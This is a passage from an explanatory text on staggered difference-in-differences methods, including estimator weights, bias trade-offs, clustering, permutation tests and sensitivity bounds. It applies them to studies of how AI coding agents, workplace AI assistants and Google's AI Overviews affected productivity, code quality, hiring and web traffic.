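However, the regression also sets each cohort's weight, and *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these weights generally don't match the cohorts' sizes. Suppose 90 countries launch in March, 10 launch in April and 10 never launch. If each dataset covers one month before launch and one month after, a cohort of n countries with m comparison countries has a weight proportional to nm/(n + m), which is 9 for the March cohort and 5 for the April cohort.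 If the effects are 1 for March and 4 for April, the stacked estimate is (9 × 1 + 5 × 4)/14 = 2.07, but the average effect over the 100 launching countries is 1.3.

| Estimator | Comparison units | Pre-treatment data used | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | Never-treated, or all units still untreated | Last period before treatment, by default | Early reactions distort the baseline; small cohorts give noisy estimates |
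| Sun and Abraham | Never-treated, or the last cohort | Last period before treatment | Early reactions; it often discards most of the untreated data |
| Imputation, including Gardner's version | All untreated observations | All earlier periods | Trends that diverge slowly over a long history |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | Units with the same previous status that keep it | Last period before the switch | Effects that outlast the treatment |
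| Stacked DiD | Usually never-treated units | Last period before treatment | Its average may not describe the treated units |
| Extended TWFE | All untreated observations | All earlier periods | Slowly diverging trends, which it has no estimates to reveal |

### Which failures do the most damage

When an assumption fails, an estimator's error depends on how much pre-treatment data it uses. Suppose a country has 10, 10 and 8 reports in the three months before a launch and 11 in the month after. The count of 8 is low because people held back that month. The comparison country's count doesn't change, and the true effect is 1. An estimator that uses only the last month before the launch as its baseline gives 11 − 8 = 3. One that uses the average of all three months gives 11 − 9.33 = 1.67, which is closer to the true effect.

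Now suppose nobody reacts early and the tool has no effect, but reports in the country are already rising by 1 a month, from 10 to 11, 12 and then 13. The last-month baseline gives a false effect of 13 − 12 = 1, while the three-month average gives 13 − 11 = 2. Averaging over more months therefore reduces the error from a brief disturbance but increases the error from a lasting trend.

Rüttenauer and Aksoy (2024), in *When Can We Use Two-Way Fixed-Effects (TWFE)*, measured this trade-off in simulations of 2,000 units over 15 periods, with 1,000 runs per condition. The table gives the average bias as a share of the true effect.

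| Condition | TWFE | Callaway–Sant'Anna and Sun–Abraham | Imputation and extended TWFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect grows steadily | 28% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Effect rises, then fades | 32% | About 0 | About 0 |
| The same, and outcomes dip in the two periods before treatment | 70% | 92% | 47% |
| Effect rises, then fades, and treated units have a steeper trend | 142% | 96% | 126% |

In the last row, the treated units' trend was only 12.5% steeper than that of the other units, which gave every estimator an error about as large as the effect itself. The exact percentages depend on the simulated effect sizes, but forbidden comparisons alone caused much less error than this modest violation of parallel trends.

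If researchers don't know how early people began to react, they can't tell how far back to move the baseline. Imputation is then the safer choice, provided the countries' outcomes weren't already diverging.

### Standard errors with few treated units

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. A tool launched in one country may have millions of users there, but anything else that happens in that country that month affects all of them. Counting each user as separate evidence therefore makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

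Suppose a study has 1,000 users in each country, and shocks common to a country account for 1% of the variation between users. The variance of a country's average is then 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99 times what it would be if the users were independent, and the correct standard error is 3.3 times as large.

Researchers therefore cluster standard errors, which allows observations within a group to move together. The groups should match the level at which treatment is assigned, such as states for a state law or countries for a launch by country. Clustering by state also allows for a state's reports in March resembling its reports in February. Chiu and colleagues advise ordinary clustered standard errors when there are more than about 50 clusters. With fewer, they recommend a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, or a jackknife that leaves out one cluster at a time.

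Adding people to each cluster doesn't make up for having few clusters. In simulations by Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals from extended TWFE contained the true group-time effect only 60% to 85% of the time with 30 clusters. Coverage was still below 95% with 100 clusters and 5,000 people, partly because the software didn't account for clustering in its last step. With few clusters, every method gave intervals for the overall effect that were too narrow.

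Clustered standard errors are unreliable when only one or two units are treated, even if there are hundreds of untreated ones, because the data contain almost no information about how much treated units vary. The usual alternative is a permutation test, including in studies that use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of untreated units. The researcher pretends that other units had the treatment and recalculates the estimate for every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, that give an estimate at least as large as the real estimate.

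There are six ways to assign A's launch date, B's launch date and no launch to the three countries. The real assignment gives an average effect of 2, and the other five give between −2.33 and 1.33. The real estimate is the largest of the six, so its one-sided p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. This is the lowest p-value possible with three countries, because the minimum is one over the number of assignments. With one treated country, a study needs at least 20 countries to reach 0.05. If two of ten countries are treated on the same date, there are 45 possible assignments and the minimum is 0.022.

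These p-values are exact if every assignment was equally likely, as in a rollout in random order. If a government acted because harm was rising, the test shows only that the change in harm was unusual, and that change might have happened without the policy.

### What a pre-trend test can miss

Every method in the table assumes parallel trends, and passing a pre-trend test is weak evidence that the assumption holds. Suppose a treated country's reports are rising by 1 a month more than the comparison's, and the standard error of the pre-trend estimate is also 1. The usual 5% test will detect the difference only about 17% of the time. The other 83% of the time, the researcher will find "no significant pre-trend" and attribute the extra rise to the treatment.

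Chiu and colleagues point out a second problem, which Jonathan Roth described in 2022. Keeping only the studies that pass the test can make the bias worse. When reports are drifting upwards, the months before launch look flat mainly if the last of them happened to be unusually low. Estimates for later months use that low month as their baseline, so they come out too high.

Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed in 2023 that researchers ask how badly parallel trends would have to fail to overturn a result. Let δ_t be the gap that would have opened between treated and comparison units by period t without the treatment. One version of their method limits how much the gap can change from one period to the next after treatment:

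|δ_(t+1) − δ_t| ≤ M × (largest change between consecutive periods before treatment)

The researcher chooses M. Suppose the largest monthly change before launch was 0.5 reports, and the estimated effects are 2 in the first month and 3 in the second. With M = 1, the gap can change by up to 0.5 a month, so the true effect is between 1.5 and 2.5 in the first month and between 2 and 4 in the second, before allowing for sampling error. The first month's range reaches zero only when M is 4, called the breakdown value. Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before treatment as after. Another version assumes that any earlier drift continues with only limited changes in its slope.

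The bounds extrapolate from past disturbances, so they give little protection against a new one on the launch date. If the company adds a "report this image" button along with its image tool after a period with little disturbance, the bounds will be narrow and may exclude the true effect.

### How much the choice of estimator matters

Researchers disagree about how much forbidden comparisons have distorted published results. Hull found that newer estimators reversed the sign of the estimate in roughly one in eight comparisons from economics papers. Chiu and colleagues found fewer reversals in political science and think other weaknesses are more serious.

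They collected 102 articles from three leading political science journals, published between 2017 and 2023. TWFE was the main method in 64 of them, and the team could reproduce the main results of 49. They then estimated the effects again by imputation. The sign never changed. The size was about the same in the typical article, though in extreme cases it fell to a quarter of the original or more than doubled. The number of statistically significant results fell with each stricter test:

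| Test | Articles with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Published TWFE estimate | 48 of 49 |
| Imputation, if parallel trends holds | 37 of 49 |
| Imputation, after subtracting the gap in the last period before treatment | 21 of 42 |
| The same, with further changes in the gap allowed (M = 0.5) | 8 of 42 |

The last two rows cover the articles with enough periods before treatment. Few articles showed clear evidence against parallel trends, though in at least six, the estimates before treatment were far enough from zero to make the assumption highly implausible. Most of the others had too little data to distinguish the estimated effect from a modest difference in trends. Chiu and colleagues call their test a high standard, and failing it doesn't show that an effect is zero.

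The drop from 48 to 37 has causes besides bias in TWFE. Imputation raised the standard error by 8% in the median article. Many of the original results were also barely significant, possibly because journals prefer significant findings, and almost any change of method would make some of them non-significant.

Chiu and colleagues' sample also understates the danger for staggered rollouts. Nine of the 49 articles studied treatments with a single starting date, where TWFE makes no forbidden comparisons, and 27 studied treatments that could switch on and off. Only the other 13 had staggered starting dates. They could run a full set of robust estimators on 11 of those, and in three articles at least one estimate had the opposite sign to the TWFE result. In two of the three, the reversed estimates were close to zero. In the third, they were large and one was significant, but the imputation estimate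 had the same sign as TWFE. Gaps in that article's data may explain some of the disagreement among the robust estimates.

In Rüttenauer and Aksoy's simulations, TWFE was wrong by about 47% when there were only two starting dates, effects kept growing, and early adopters responded differently from late ones. The bias was smaller when adoption dates were spread out. A product that reaches a few countries in two waves is closer to the case with the larger bias.

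Chiu and colleagues recommend running at least one robust estimator alongside TWFE and finding out why any results differ. They put more weight on why adoption happened when it did. A comparison is more credible if something unrelated to the outcome's trend influenced adoption dates, such as a lottery or an instrument (an outside factor that affects the outcome only by shifting adoption dates).

### An AI assistant for support agents

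*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a staggered rollout in which the choice of comparison group matters. The data cover 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company, which gave them an AI assistant on different dates. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, read customer chats and suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents and close to zero for the most skilled.

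The effect also appears to have grown with use. Agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time. When software outages shut the assistant down, agents still worked faster than they had before getting it, and the difference was larger for those who had used it longer. Forbidden comparisons with these improving agents would tend to make a TWFE estimate too small. Comparing new users with agents who don't yet have the assistant avoids this bias.

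Estimators that avoid forbidden comparisons can still be biased if the treatment changes who remains in the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer agents quit after getting the assistant, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. After a few months, the group with the assistant includes novices who would otherwise have left, while the group still waiting for it has lost similar novices. Giving each agent a constant removes permanent differences in speed, but novices improve quickly with practice, with or without AI. The group that keeps more novices would therefore speed up faster even if the assistant had no effect on speed, so the comparison also has to account for each agent's months of experience.

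## AI coding agents adopted project by project

In the support-agent study, the company decided when each worker got the AI assistant, but open-source software projects decide for themselves when to adopt a coding agent. This makes the timing harder to trust as a basis for causal estimates. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* estimates what happened to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The agent can edit many files, run commands and test its own changes while a programmer supervises.

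### Dating adoption from a configuration file

Programmers can give Cursor standing instructions by adding a configuration file to their project. GitHub records the date of every change, so the researchers used the date of the first change to such a file as the project's adoption date. In March 2025 they found these files in 3,306 projects. To filter out toy projects and homework, they kept only the 806 with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks). Most of the 806 adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

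The researchers compared adopters with similar projects that never added the file. For each of the main adoption months, they fitted a model that predicts a project's probability of adopting from its age, its activity in each of the previous six months (active users, releases, reported issues and so on) and its earlier totals. Entering the six months separately distinguishes a growing project from a shrinking one with the same total. They then paired each adopter with the three non-adopters that had the closest predicted probability and the same main programming language. Many adopters shared a match, so there are 1,380 comparison projects rather than 2,418.

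Given one adopter and one non-adopter, the model assigned the adopter the higher probability of adoption 83% to 91% of the time. Adopters were therefore very different from other projects, and matching reduced the difference but did not remove it. Before adoption, adopters averaged 10,103 recorded events on GitHub, compared with 2,443 for their matches. The project constants remove that gap, but not any difference in growth.

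The researchers used the imputation estimator on monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025. They predicted each untreated outcome from the project and month constants, plus the project's age, lines of code, contributors, new stars and new issues.

### A short burst of output

On average, adopting Cursor raised the number of lines added per month by 28.6%. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 2.6%, which is not statistically significant. Warnings from static analysis, which inspects code without running it, rose by 30.3%. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 41.6%.

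Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but showed no significant gain after the second. The data cover about 5.6 months after adoption per project, and the outcomes are in logarithms, so a fourfold increase in one month followed by no effect would average about 28%. The first month can therefore account for nearly all of the published 28.6% gain, so that figure doesn't describe a typical month with Cursor.

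Warnings and complexity stayed high after output had fallen back, but messy code alone probably does not explain the fall. A separate model in the study links higher complexity to lower output later. By that model's estimates, complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings rise about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor. The researchers think it highly plausible that many programmers tried the tool eagerly, became frustrated and then used it less or gave it up.

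### Three estimators and two answers about quality

The study's appendix repeats the analysis with TWFE and with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Imputation (main estimate) | TWFE | Callaway–Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | +17.8%* | −0.7% |
| Lines added | +28.6%* | +82.7%* | +53.6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3%* | +18.5%* | −10.5% |
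| Code complexity | +41.6%* | +26.0%* | −3.8% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% | +1.6% | −0.3% |

All three methods show an increase in lines added. The TWFE figures differ from the main estimates as expected from the earlier invented examples. TWFE tends to overstate an effect that fades, as the gain in output did, and to understate one that grows, as the effect on complexity may have.

The quality results are less certain, because the two estimators that avoid forbidden comparisons disagree. The researchers point out that many cohorts contain fewer than 100 projects, which makes Callaway and Sant'Anna's method noisy. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because that method's 95% confidence intervals, about −30% to +14% for warnings and −23% to +20% for complexity, both exclude the corresponding main estimates.

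The researchers also note that imputation adjusts for each project's characteristics in the current month, while their version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses only characteristics from before adoption. For codebase size, this difference should work in the opposite direction. Adjusting for current size removes the warnings that come with extra code, so Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which doesn't make that adjustment, should give the larger estimate.

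Another possibility is that adopters' code was already becoming more complex slightly faster than their matches' code. Imputation is more sensitive to such a slow divergence than Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. All five outcomes passed the pre-trend test, but such a test can miss a slow divergence. The researchers advise caution about the quality findings.

They also checked whether the results depend on the version of Cursor, whose agent arrived in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025. Splitting the adopters at these dates (166 projects adopted Cursor before the agent's release and 635 after) left the main pattern unchanged, apart from slightly weaker effects on warnings and complexity. This is only a rough test of the agent, because projects that adopted Cursor early could switch to the agent later.

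### Problems and problems per line

Code quality can also appear to rise or fall depending on the denominator the researcher chooses. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted a coding agent with 77 matched projects, over 13 months each. They counted architectural smells, which are faults in how parts of a program depend on one another, such as two components that each need the other to work.

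Larsen and Moghaddam found that smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% after adoption because the amount of code grew. When they estimated the two parts of the ratio separately, the amount of code had grown by 12.8%, while the number of smells had hardly changed (+1.1%, not significant). The lower ratio is therefore not evidence that agents improve software architecture.

The same check works for any ratio, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference:

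effect on log(smells/lines) = effect on log(smells) − effect on log(lines)

With their estimates, this gives 0.011 − 0.120 = −0.109, a fall of about 10%. The published fall is smaller because they added 1 to each quantity before taking logarithms, which lets the data include months with no smells. Without the added 1, and using only months with at least one smell, the fall is 13.0%.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from −8% to +11%, so a moderate rise is still possible. The analysis software ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, which then dropped out of the analysis. Under the most pessimistic assumption about these missing projects, smells per thousand lines fell by only 2.3%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

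Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside each component while respecting the boundaries between components. That would reconcile their result with the Cursor study's, though they haven't tested this explanation. They also infer that code in the Cursor study got worse per line, because warnings rose 30% while lines added rose 28.6%. These percentages aren't comparable, because the warnings cover the whole codebase and the lines added are one month's new code. In a project with 100,000 lines that normally adds 5,000 a month, a 28.6% rise in lines added means 1,430 extra lines, or 1.4% of the codebase.

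*Speed at the Cost of Quality* adjusts for codebase size by including lines of code among the variables that predict each untreated outcome. The prediction for a month after adoption uses the project's actual size in that month, including any code that Cursor wrote. The 30% estimate is therefore meant to exclude warnings that come simply from having more code, although a maintainer would have to deal with those too. The estimates from the study's separate model, which also accounts for codebase size, show no effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. The evidence that Cursor made code more complex for its size is thus stronger than the evidence about warnings, though it must be weighed against the Callaway–Sant'Anna result.

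### Why a project adopts in a particular month

Suppose a team decides in June to rebuild its app, installs Cursor for the job, and adds the configuration file in the same week. The team would have written far more code than usual in June even without Cursor, but the estimated effect of Cursor includes the whole increase. This kind of timing would produce a burst of output in the first month that soon fades.

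Matching can't solve the problem, because the plan to rebuild the app doesn't show up in the previous six months of activity. The pre-trend test can't detect the plan either, because it would only reveal adopters that were already diverging from their matches between six and two months before adoption, and this team looked ordinary until June. The two checks do make it less likely that Cursor merely attracted projects that were already growing fast.

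A related problem is that adoption is dated from the commit that adds the file, so every adopter has at least one commit in its first month, while a comparison project may have none. The researchers repeated the analysis using only months with at least one commit, and then only months with at least ten. The main findings held, though the effects were smaller.

Quispe and Xu (2026) faced both problems in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code adds a line naming itself as co-author to the commits it helps write, and Quispe and Xu dated each developer's adoption from the first such line. They compared 2,813 developers who adopted it between April and September 2025 with 2,533 who adopted it later, using each later adopter as a comparison only until that developer adopted it.

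In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages than expected. They had averaged 0.9 a month beforehand, counting inactive months as zero. The increase was 1.2 languages a month later and 0.7 the month after that. Some of the initial increase was automatic, because 77% of first Claude commits contained code in at least one programming language. The initial increase was still 1.6 when Quispe and Xu removed the languages in that first commit from every month of the developer's record, and 1.7 when they instead removed every commit that named Claude as co-author. They also repeated the analysis with every adoption date moved a year earlier, and found no effect at the false dates.

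Quispe and Xu call their results "event-time associations", not causal effects. A developer who decides to write an app in an unfamiliar language may install Claude Code for that reason, in which case the project causes both the adoption and the new language. Their checks rule out a counting error and a general difference in trends, but none of them would detect a new project that starts in the month of adoption. Commits that didn't name Claude also rose by 18 a month at adoption. Quispe and Xu see this as a sign that developers were themselves working on code the agent had written, but a new project would also raise that number.

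The Cursor study is equally vulnerable to this problem, and its stronger causal claims depend on an assumption that Quispe and Xu were unwilling to make.

### Whether anyone used the tool

A configuration file shows that somebody set Cursor up, but not how many of the project's programmers used it or for how long. The estimates in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* are therefore effects of setting up Cursor, averaged over heavy users, light users and teams that dropped it. Projects can also use Cursor without adding the file, so some of the comparison projects may have used it too.

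The researchers looked for signs of heavier Cursor use. The effects on warnings and complexity were larger in the 379 projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files also wrote at least 80% of the commits. The effects were also larger when the researchers excluded months after adoption in which no one changed a Cursor file. This second check is weaker, because a team that is adjusting its AI settings is probably having a busy month anyway.

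Comparison projects may use other AI tools. Asking ChatGPT for code or accepting autocomplete suggestions leaves no trace in a project's files. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever AI people already used, which is likely smaller than the effect of Cursor compared with no AI. Among the adopters, 382 had files suggesting they might also use another AI tool, usually GitHub Copilot. The effects were somewhat stronger in the other 419.

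### A company where everyone had the same target

Usage logs solve part of this measurement problem. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (batches of code changes that developers submit and colleagues approve). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by some of the same researchers as the Cursor study, uses the company's logs to see when each developer first used an AI tool.

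Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers don't try to estimate the effect of the mandate itself, because it reached every developer on the same day, leaving no comparison group, and they can't separate its effect from those of other company-wide changes. Instead they estimate the effect of starting to use AI, with data on 451 adopters and 113 developers who never adopted. Since all the developers had the same target, any response to it that they all shared cancels out.

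The size of the effect depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Estimated rise in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Developer constants and one shift after the mandate | 42% |
| Developer and month constants (TWFE) | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 18% (not significant) |
| Imputation | 14% (significant only at the 10% level) |

The researchers argue that the last two methods understate an effect that grows with use. But both methods allow the effect to change from month to month, so growth alone wouldn't make their estimates too low. The estimates would be too low if AI had also raised the output of the comparison developers, and there are signs that it did. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Using the labels as well as the logs to identify AI use raises the first estimate from 42% to 51%. Almost everybody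 had adopted AI by early 2026, so the estimates for later months also depend on a small and unusual group of developers who hadn't.

An eager developer might start using AI and working longer hours in the same month, but extra working days explain at most a fifth of the total gain in the study. Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the gain either, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

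The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. This change matters most for safety, but this design can't attribute it to AI adoption. Automated review reached all developers at about the same time, whether or not they used AI themselves, so the month constants absorb it.

### Using contract reviews to shift the date

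A stronger design needs a factor that affects when people adopt and has no other connection to the outcome. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found such a factor in corporate purchasing. They studied how GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, affected hiring at 5,414 companies that were already paying for GitHub's code-hosting service when the business version of Copilot launched in January 2023.

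In their data, a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters is badly misleading. Companies that later bought Copilot had been hiring unusually fast in 2021, and their hiring then slowed more sharply in 2022. Comparing the two groups before and after the release of ChatGPT suggests that AI reduced technical hiring by 10.1% but increased the number of technical staff by 6.7%. Neither number is a reliable estimate of AI's effect, because the groups were already on different paths before the release.

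Large companies rarely buy software on impulse, because lawyers, security staff and budget holders all have to agree. These people already meet for scheduled reviews of the company's GitHub contract, so a review is an easy moment to add Copilot. Raymond and Dillon used the date of each company's first review after the launch, as it stood in GitHub's records in December 2022. The review date serves as an instrument, and the method combines it with a staggered DiD in three steps:

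1. **First stage.** Estimate how reaching a review affects adoption. Twelve months after their review, companies were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than they would have been without one.
2. **Reduced form.** Estimate how reaching a review affects hiring. After twelve months, technical hiring was 7.6% lower.
3. **Ratio.** Divide the second effect by the first. In logarithms, −0.079/0.193 = −0.41, which is a fall of about 34%.

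The first two steps use the imputation estimator to compare reviewed companies with companies still waiting for a review. The division is needed because most reviews didn't change whether a company had Copilot a year later. If the whole 7.6% fall came from the 19.3% of companies whose status did change, their hiring must have fallen by much more. The result applies only to those companies, not to the ones that would have bought Copilot by then anyway or the ones that still hadn't bought it.

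The ratio is an effect of Copilot only if reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, which economists call the exclusion restriction. This would fail if companies set hiring budgets at the same time of year as they review contracts. Raymond and Dillon found that reviews before the business version launched had no effect on technical hiring, though they could follow those reviews for only two quarters. Reviews after the launch had no detectable effect on the hiring of accountants, which counts against a general hiring freeze. Companies with early reviews were larger, but allowing trends to differ by company size barely changed the results.

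The method also assumes that no company adopts *later* because of its review, and that hiring depends on whether a company has Copilot, not how long it has had it. The second assumption is doubtful. Suppose a review leads a company to buy Copilot in month 2 instead of month 8. By month 12 the company has Copilot either way, so it adds nothing to the 19.3-point difference in adoption. But if longer use reduces hiring further, it still adds to the 7.6% fall in hiring, making the ratio too large.

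The ratio is imprecise in any case. With quarterly data, the estimated fall is 29%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The 7.6% fall is better supported because it is an estimate of the effect of reaching a review, which doesn't require the exclusion restriction. Its interval runs from less than 1% to 14%. The decline was concentrated in junior jobs in the technical roles that involve the most coding, and Raymond and Dillon detected no rise in the number of technical staff leaving.

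Their hiring data end in June 2025, and the Copilot features they describe are code completion and a chat window, so the results may not apply to agents that complete whole tasks. Companies also buy newer AI tools at scheduled contract reviews, and Raymond and Dillon propose using the review dates in the same way.

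## AI features released country by country

When a company launches a feature one country at a time, users don't choose the launch date, so their own plans can't explain its timing. This avoids the main weakness of the coding-agent studies. But these rollouts have only a handful of launch dates and often leave only one or two usable comparison countries. They are also hard to study with public data that don't record where each user lives.

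### The calendar for AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Publishers fear that people who read a summary will no longer visit the pages behind it, while Google argues that the links in the summaries send people to useful pages. Two studies of the rollout, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) and *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), give these launch dates:

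| Date | Where Google launched AI Overviews |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | United States |
| August 2024 | Britain, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil |
| October 2024 onwards | Further countries, for a total of more than 100 by early 2025 |
| Early 2025 | First EU markets |

A launch date doesn't show how often people saw a summary. To measure that, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent the same 11,372 English-language queries to Google in 2024 and 2025, simulating searches from different countries. They report that AI Overviews were available in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 of the 243 countries they tested in 2025. The 14 without them in 2025 included France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba.

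The 2024 queries covered only the seven countries where Google had launched by August, so the figure of 7 is little evidence about the rest of the world. Google announced its next expansion that October, while those queries were still running. Researchers therefore can't use the audit to date the launch in the other 222 countries.

The share of queries that return a summary is useful for measuring how strong the treatment was. In the United States, this share rose from 42% in 2024 to 67% in 2025. In most countries with summaries, it was between 55% and 70% in 2025, but it was only 8.3% in Somalia and 7.4% in Iceland. Searches in Icelandic or German may have different rates. A treated-or-untreated indicator would have the same value for Iceland and the United States, and would not show the US increase.

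### Wikipedia in English, German and French

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated how AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia from search engines. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes counts of these visits by article and language but not by country, so the researchers compared language editions. They treated the English edition as exposed from May 2024, because about 40% of its traffic comes from the United States, and used the German and French editions for comparison. They matched 499,927 articles between English and German and 530,873 between English and French, and followed them from December 2023 to December 2024, before AI Overviews launched in the EU.

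They used a Poisson regression, in which parallel trends applies to percentage changes:

E[R_ilm] = exp(a_il + b_m + β · English_l · Post_m)

R_ilm is the number of search visits to article i in language l in month m, a_il is a constant for each article in each language, and b_m is a constant for each month. Post is 1 from May 2024. Readers can reproduce the estimates by hand from the study's average visits per article.

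| | December to April | May to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched to German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched to French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

English visits fell to 0.843 of their earlier level and German visits to 0.892. The ratio is 0.843/0.892 = 0.945, a relative fall of 5.45%. The same calculation with French gives 4.82%. The average of the two implies about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month. (Zhang and colleagues cite a fall of about 15% from this study, but its October 2026 version gives these smaller figures.)

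The estimate depends heavily on comparing percentage falls rather than numbers of visits. Subtracting the German fall of 68 visits from the English fall of 663 would put the effect at 595 visits, or 14% of the English baseline, but this assumes that an article with 4,222 visits would normally lose the same number as an article with 624.

The estimates pass several checks. Wikimedia doesn't publish counts below 10, but filling the gaps with 0 or 10 in either language moves the results by less than 0.1 percentage points. A false launch date in March 2024 produces no significant effect. The event studies show some significant differences before May, but these are small compared with the later drop.

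Rambachan and Roth's method gives a breakdown value of about 0.40 for German and 0.35 for French. Both are well below the benchmark of 1, but the method allows the gap to widen every month. Over eight months, a value of 0.40 allows an average gap of 0.40 × 4.5 = 1.8 times the largest monthly change seen before the launch.

Seasonal differences are harder to rule out. The five months before the launch run from December to April, and the data don't cover May to December of any earlier year. If English readers' searches usually drop more over the summer than German readers' searches, the estimate includes that difference.

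The choice of comparison language also matters more than the standard errors suggest. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan repeated the analysis with 315,054 articles in English and Japanese, stopping in July 2024 because Japan got AI Overviews in August. The estimated fall was 16.5%. English visits fell by about 15%, much as in the other two samples, but Japanese visits rose by 1.5%. The researchers treat this result only as support for the direction of the effect, since the Japanese edition has a very different audience and the period is shorter. Each comparison has only one exposed and one unexposed language, so adding more articles can't show which language gives the right counterfactual.

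### Using language as a stand-in for country

Most readers of the English edition were outside the United States, and some readers of the German edition were inside it. If p is the share of each edition's search traffic from people with access to AI Overviews, and τ is the percentage effect on those people, then approximately

estimated effect = (p_English − p_German) × τ

If 40% of English-edition traffic and no German-edition traffic came from people with access, an estimated fall of 5.45% implies a fall of 5.45/0.40 = 13.6% among American readers. If 5% of German-edition traffic also came from people with access, the implied fall is 5.45/0.35 = 15.6%. Misclassified readers therefore push the estimate towards zero, if the effect has the same sign everywhere. Searches on other engines, and Google searches that return no summary, push it further towards zero. The 13.6% is only a rough guide,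 because Britain and India gained access in August, which raised the English-edition share partway through the period.

This reasoning covers only errors about who was exposed. Using language as a proxy also makes the estimate depend on trends in every other country where people read English Wikipedia. Suppose AI Overviews had no effect, but search visits from outside the United States fell 9% more than German visits because people there were turning to chatbots. Those visits make up 60% of the English total, so the estimate would show a fall of 5.4%. Differing trends can bias the estimate in either direction, and a larger sample of articles doesn't reduce that bias.

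### Reddit and the choice of treatment date

Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction on Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums. Google bars sexually explicit material from AI Overviews but allows it in ordinary results, so the researchers compared 70,683 general forums with 34,329 adult forums, using daily data from January 2024 to July 2025. Comments in the general forums rose by 12.0% relative to the adult forums after the six-country launch on 15 August 2024.

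If the treatment date is instead 14 May, the date of the American launch, the estimate is 10.1%. Neither date gives a clean comparison, because only Americans had the summaries during the three months between May and August. Those months fall in the "before" period with the August date and in the "after" period with the May date.

The two estimates together show when the increase happened. Let a be the average widening of the gap between general and adult forums in the 93 days between the launches, and b the average widening in the 351 days after the second launch. Both are in comments per forum per day, relative to the first 134 days of 2024. The two regressions then give

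August date: b − (93/227)a = 12.62

May date: (93a + 351b)/444 = 10.68

The solution is a = 1.3 and b = 13.2, so nearly all of the increase came after August. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger August estimate to the international launch adding to the effect of the American one. But if the summaries send people to Reddit, the American launch should have had a clear effect too. Perhaps that effect built slowly, or Google showed few summaries at first. Something else may also have raised activity in general forums from the autumn. The American presidential election in November 2024 is an obvious candidate, since people discuss politics far more in general forums than in adult ones. Comments peaked in February 2025, just after the change of president, but leaving out that month lowers the estimate only to 11.2%.

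### Were the adult forums really unexposed?

Zhang and colleagues checked Google searches by hand and found that AI Overviews cited only general-audience material. However, they classified a forum as adult if more than half of its posts in December 2023 carried an over-18 flag, so nearly half of the posts in an "adult" forum could be eligible for a summary. If summaries sent readers to those posts, the estimate is too small.

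AI Overviews could also take visitors from adult forums, because a summary pushes down the ordinary results, which can include those forums. DiD would count this loss as a gain for general forums, making the estimate too large.

The average for adult forums fell from 32.3 to 28.8 comments a day, while the average for general forums rose from 105.4 to 114.5. The fall in adult forums accounts for 3.4 of the 12.6 comments in the estimated effect, more than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues argue that American age-verification laws can't explain the fall, because those laws apply to sites where adult material makes up at least about a third of the content, and Reddit's share is far lower. This rules out one cause of a separate trend in adult forums, but there may be others.

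The estimate here also depends on the scale. Zhang and colleagues assume that without AI Overviews, the number of comments would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If we instead assume the same percentage change, as in the Wikipedia study, the averages imply a 22% rise (1.087/0.893 = 1.22).

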